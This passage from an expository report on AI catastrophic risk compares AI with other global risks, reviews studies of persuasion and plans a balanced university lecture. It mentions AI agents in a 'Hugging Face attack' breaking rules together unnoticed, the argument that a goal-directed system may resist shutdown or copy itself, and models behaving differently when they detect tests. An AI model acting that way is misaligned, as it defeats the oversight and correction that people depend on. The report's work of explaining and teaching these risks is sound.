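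Open-weight models also have advantages. Independent researchers can study them directly, small companies can use them cheaply, and their availability makes it harder for a few firms or governments to control AI. A rule against publishing the most capable models would reduce the risk of malicious use, but it could make it easier for a small group to seize power. A narrower rule might require developers to test for specific dangerous abilities before publication, but such testing is difficult.

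### AI beside the other risks

The table compares how far people can control four of the risks. For asteroids, "control" means the ability to change their course.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Thousands of advanced chips for training, far fewer for use | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Skill and some materials, none of them as scarce | None |
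| Ease of verification | Fair for large data centres, poor for research and for a model's goals | Fairly good for missiles and large enrichment plants | Poor, because the same equipment serves medicine | Very good, since several countries can check an orbit |
| Warning time | Unknown, perhaps years of small incidents or almost none | Years for a new weapons programme, minutes for a missile attack | Days or weeks after the first cases | Decades for most large asteroids already found |
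| Who controls it | A few companies and governments, plus anyone with open weights | Nine governments | Many public and private laboratories | Nobody, though a few space agencies could deflect one |
| Benefits forgone by stopping it | Potentially enormous | Deterrence, whose value people dispute | Little from banning weapons, more from restricting research | None |

AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons while a developer is training a model, because training, like uranium enrichment, needs large, specialised facilities that inspectors can visit. A government can run nuclear power stations without making bombs, and inspectors can measure how far it has enriched its uranium. But no comparable measurement separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise.

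A published AI model is like a pathogen in that it is easy to copy and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Countries may break a ban if nobody can check compliance, as happened with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards.

Of the four risks, AI may be the hardest to deal with politically, because the people best placed to stop its development expect to profit from it, and so do many of their customers. Asteroids are the easiest, because no company makes money from an impact and no government gains by letting one happen.

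### Judging what has never happened

Yudkowsky's second chapter in the 2008 volume, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, applies findings from experiments on human judgement to disasters that nobody has lived through. Psychologists have since found that many well-known results don't hold up when others repeat the experiments, so it is worth checking whether the findings used in the chapter have.

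The chapter's evidence on lack of precedent comes partly from flood insurance, which people often refuse even when the government subsidises it heavily, apparently because they find it hard to imagine a flood worse than those they remember. Later research supports this: the economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that American households buy more flood insurance after a flood, but that the increase fades within about a decade. No past human extinction can prompt people to take precautions, and smaller AI incidents may do so only temporarily.

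Scope neglect means that people's concern barely grows with the size of a problem. In a 1993 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In later surveys, people often offered more to save more, but usually far less than in proportion. Somebody who is very worried about a disaster that would kill ten million people is therefore unlikely to be 800 times as worried about one that would kill eight billion.

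Vivid stories can also distort judgement by making a detailed scenario seem more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the diplomatic break alone. Researchers have reproduced this error many times, but it becomes less common when they ask how many cases out of 100 would fit each description.

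Stories about AI can lead people to overestimate or underestimate its risk. A detailed account of a system that escapes, copies itself and takes over the power grid may feel more probable than the general claim that people could lose control of AI, even though the added details make it less probable. Someone who knows the idea mainly from films may instead dismiss the general claim along with the story.

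The chapter's material on bystanders has held up less well. In experiments from the 1960s, people who saw smoke filling a room were much less likely to report it if others were there and did nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that people might respond to global risks in the same way, each waiting for someone else to act. But a 2019 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts found that at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and that help was more likely when more people were present. If governments wait for each other to regulate AI, the reasons in the payoff table may be enough to explain it without a psychological explanation.

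Yudkowsky warned readers against using the chapter to dismiss their opponents. A sceptic may be right that vivid stories cause the fear of AI, and a worried person may be right that sceptics are calm because there is no precedent, but neither explanation shows how an AI system will behave.

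## How can the subject be introduced to an academic audience?

One lecture is unlikely to change the minds of people who have already thought hard about AI risk. It can persuade newcomers, but they may leave more confident than the evidence justifies. A sensible aim is that listeners can explain the case for and against, whatever they conclude.

### Two months of argument

The follow-up to the 2022 forecasting tournament shows that even a long debate may achieve little. Hadshar and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 worried participants were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

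The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but debate was only part of the reason. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The worried and sceptical participants understood each other's arguments, but the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the example of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities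 would change their views.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they are a poor guide to how an undecided audience would respond. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped to find the worried participants. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a future in which people live comfortably under AI control. "Sceptic" is a slightly misleading label, since some sceptics said that even a 1% risk would be high.

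### AI researchers who saw the arguments

A short reading seems to change opinion very little. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Each read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people reached the final part, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

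The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. (It is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.)

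Field suggests that much scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak. Knowing the term explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. About 90% of those invited did not respond, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme.

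Long conversations look more promising. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the main arguments to them. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry.

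The choice of material matters too. In a pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical or frightening ones. A talk by Carlsmith on his argument was rated lowest. The ratings measured how much the researchers liked each piece, agreed with it and found it informative, not how well it explained the risk. A commenter pointed out that the top-rated series said little about AI risk.

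### Newcomers

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took audience questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's answers from before the event with their answers from after it.

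The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, and academics responded much like everyone else. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

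Although the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker is an author of the paper, the result for confidence deserves lecturers' attention. The 15 newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Specialists who have studied the question for years still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, so an hour's talk gave these listeners little reason to be more confident in their estimates.

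Isolated arguments move people much less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, describes a series of informal polls of about 570 Americans. In the main one, reading a single argument led 20% of people to raise their estimate of the risk and 15% to lower it. As a control, the pollsters included an argument that AI would contribute a great deal to music production, and it was among the three that people found most compelling. A lecturer therefore learns very little by asking an audience whether an argument was compelling.

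In an earlier round, the pollsters listed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimates and seven raised them. A teacher should include the counterarguments because they are part of the subject, even though a campaigner might conclude from this result that it is better to leave them out.

### Framing and real examples

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. The study aimed to find what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, and it only ranked the messages against one another. The results are useful to campaigners, but a lecturer introducing catastrophic risk would change the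 subject by discussing unemployment instead of extinction.

Real incidents may be more persuasive than warnings from famous people. In July and August 2026, the communications firm Engagious tested scripts about AI on focus groups of American conservatives and liberals. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that an account of the Hugging Face attack, which replaced those warnings in the second round, made catastrophic risk seem plausible to both groups. The firm gives no figures for the size of the effect and changed other parts of the script at the same time. Still, the result fits what the sceptics in the forecasting study said would change their minds.

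Emphasis can also change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Nobody has shown that a lecture on catastrophic risk has a similar effect, but lecturers should assume that their choice of examples can influence the audience.

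### Where existing introductions begin

Five introductions to the subject start in quite different places. The longest of those that deal only with AI is the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

| Introduction | Where it starts | What it takes for granted | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | People think they understand AI when they don't | Patience with abstract argument | Listeners with firm preconceptions |
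| AI Safety Atlas, chapter on risks | AI is becoming more capable | The Atlas's previous chapter, on capabilities | Students on a technical course |
| Hendrycks's textbook | A survey of catastrophic AI risks | Little technical background | A course lasting a term |
| *The Era of Global Risk* | The history and study of global risk | That readers want to prevent such disasters | Listeners from several disciplines |
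| Article in *BMJ Global Health* | Aims shared with public health | Interest in population health and inequality | Health researchers |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the Atlas chapter, sorts risks clearly by cause and severity, and connects each to behaviour that people have already observed. But it opens with the claim that more capable systems create larger risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute when they distinguish capability from power. A lecturer who borrowed this opening would need to defend that claim.

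*The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), takes the opposite approach. Half of its ten chapters are about how to study global risks in general, and only the last two are devoted to AI. This gives readers something to compare AI with, but it would take far too long in a lecture. The editors deliberately spend little time on why anyone should care, reasoning that most people would want protection from such disasters. That works for a pandemic, but sceptics about AI risk usually doubt that the danger exists.

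*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* starts from its readers' existing work of protecting populations and reducing health inequalities. It then presents AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. This is a good way to get these readers to consider the subject, but the article calls all these risks "low-probability", and the probability of an AI catastrophe is one of the main things in dispute.

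All five come from people who take the risk seriously. A course that used any of them would also need a sceptical text, such as *AI as Normal Technology*.

### A 50-minute lecture

This plan puts observed behaviour before theory and gives the main argument and the case against it eight minutes each.

| Minutes | Part | Claim to establish | How strongly to state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A problem from the audience's own field | People can prepare for a disaster that has never happened | As fact, with an example |
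| 4–9 | What a global catastrophic risk is | The evidence on AI is much weaker than the evidence on asteroids | As fact |
| 9–15 | What AI can do, and the Hugging Face attack | AI agents have broken rules together without their developer noticing for days | As fact, adding that people could still stop them |
| 15–23 | The argument about loss of control | A capable system with the wrong goal could have reason to resist correction | As a plausible argument that nobody has tested on a system able to take power |
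| 23–28 | Malicious use, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment | Making AI obedient would not remove every danger | Firmly, while leaving the likelihood of each open |
| 28–36 | The case against | Well-informed people reject the conclusion for serious reasons | As firmly as the argument for it |
| 36–40 | The odds | Estimates are judgements, and they differ enormously | As fact, without endorsing a number |
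| 40–50 | Questions | Many objections are still open questions for researchers | Plainly, including "nobody knows" |

Wording matters most between minutes 15 and 23. The lecturer can say that "a system that plans ahead to reach a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off", which listeners can examine, rather than "AI will resist being switched off", a prediction that nobody can support. The lecturer can also put the six premises on one slide and ask everyone to write down the one they doubt most. This makes the argument easier to follow for people who distrust long arguments, and it shows the lecturer which objections to spend time on.

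The case against should include slow adoption, the difficulty of killing everyone and the superforecasters' low estimates. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about podcast debates on AI, sorts the disputed premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, which is a useful way to organise the case. The paper traces the disagreement over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* could serve as a handout, since it sets out each argument with selected counterarguments.

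Probability estimates come late in the lecture so that the audience doesn't spend it defending or attacking a number. Two estimates of the same event by the same date work best, such as the 3% and 0.38% from the 2022 tournament. A lecturer who runs short of time should shorten the overview of AI's abilities, because cutting the objections would make the lecture one-sided.

### Changing the opening

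Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, advises speakers to start from the audience's values instead of their own. In European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), he gives the example of American conservatives who talk about "energy independence" instead of climate change. A lecturer can change the opening question to suit the audience while making the same claims just as strongly. Any comparison the lecturer uses will be inexact in some way, and the lecturer should say how.

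| Audience | Opening question | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologists | How would you prepare for a disease with no known cases? | A virus doesn't behave better because someone is testing it |
| Engineers | What would you do with a component that passes every test by cheating? | Engineers usually know what each part is for, but nobody wrote a model's goals |
| Economists | Who should pay when a company's product puts everybody at risk? | There are no past losses from which to price the risk |
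| Security scholars | Can rivals limit a technology that both expect to need? | A missile has no goals, and inspectors can count missiles |
| Philosophers | Which of these six premises would you reject? | Several premises depend on evidence, so analysis alone can't settle them |

Engineers may need the least philosophy and the most detail about what the Hugging Face agents did. Philosophers may be happy to discuss the premises for the whole hour, so they need reminding that some of the evidence is new. Economists will probably be more familiar with a calculation of what a small reduction in risk is worth than with an appeal to future generations.

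### Common mistakes

Pictures of humanlike robots suggest that AI is dangerous only if it has a metal body or hates people. People readily think of films even without such pictures. When Engagious described the Hugging Face attack and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, participants began naming *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. A diagram of what the agents did in the attack would be more accurate than a picture of a robot.

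Another mistake is to give one probability without saying what it covers. The slide should show the event and the date next to the figure.

Lecturers also tend to conflate malicious use with loss of control. The possibility that a terrorist could use AI to design a virus is not a reason to think that AI could escape human control. In the 2022 interviews, 17 researchers said misuse worried them more than misalignment. Shermohammed and Gates advise speakers to separate the two clearly.

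Presenting either camp as the consensus is equally misleading. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A lecturer who quoted only one figure could make the same experts look alarmed or dismissive.

### Five common questions

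These five questions are based on objections that AI researchers raised in Field's survey and the 2022 interviews. Nobody seems to have counted the questions academic audiences ask.

An audience may ask whether the risk is too far away to worry about, as 42% thought in the survey. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Even the sceptics in the forecasting study thought very capable AI likely by 2100.

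A machine can pursue a goal without having feelings or wishes. A chess program selects moves that make checkmate more likely, though it has no desire to win. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will pursue goals that nobody gave them, and how persistently.

If something goes wrong with an AI system today, we can usually switch it off, provided we notice in time. That would be harder if the system had copied itself elsewhere, or if hospitals and armies had come to depend on it.

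Developers find many faults in testing, as OpenAI did before it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

Some in the audience may ask whether other problems matter more. Many do more harm today. How much to spend on reducing the risk from AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the money would make it less likely, and people can disagree about both.

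### When teaching becomes advocacy

Some critics think that teaching this subject tends to promote one side. Devoting a whole lecture to a possible catastrophe implies that it deserves that much attention, and much of the material comes from organisations that want action on the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint about AI Impacts, which has received money from a fund linked to effective altruism. Some researchers suspect that the movement influenced how AI Impacts framed questions about existential risk in its survey of AI scientists.

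The criticism is partly justified, because newcomers are the easiest people to persuade and the least able to notice what a speaker has left out, and several of the studies above were designed to find what persuades people. However, the funding behind a claim doesn't show that it is false, and critics can have interests of their own. Universities also teach nuclear strategy and climate policy, subjects on which many lecturers hold strong views. Leaving AI risk out would not be neutral either, since students would still hear about it from companies, campaigners and films.

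As a precaution, a lecturer can disclose any relevant funding and have a colleague who disagrees check the slides or, better, present the opposing case. If asked for a personal estimate of the risk, the lecturer can give one, making clear that it is only one person's view. The lecture should not end with a petition or a request for donations.

A lecturer can test how well a talk introduced the subject by asking listeners to write the strongest case for the side they find less convincing, then having someone on that side mark it. If most of them do badly, the lecturer probably explained that side badly. This is a better test than counting how many people became more or less worried, which would reward persuasion.
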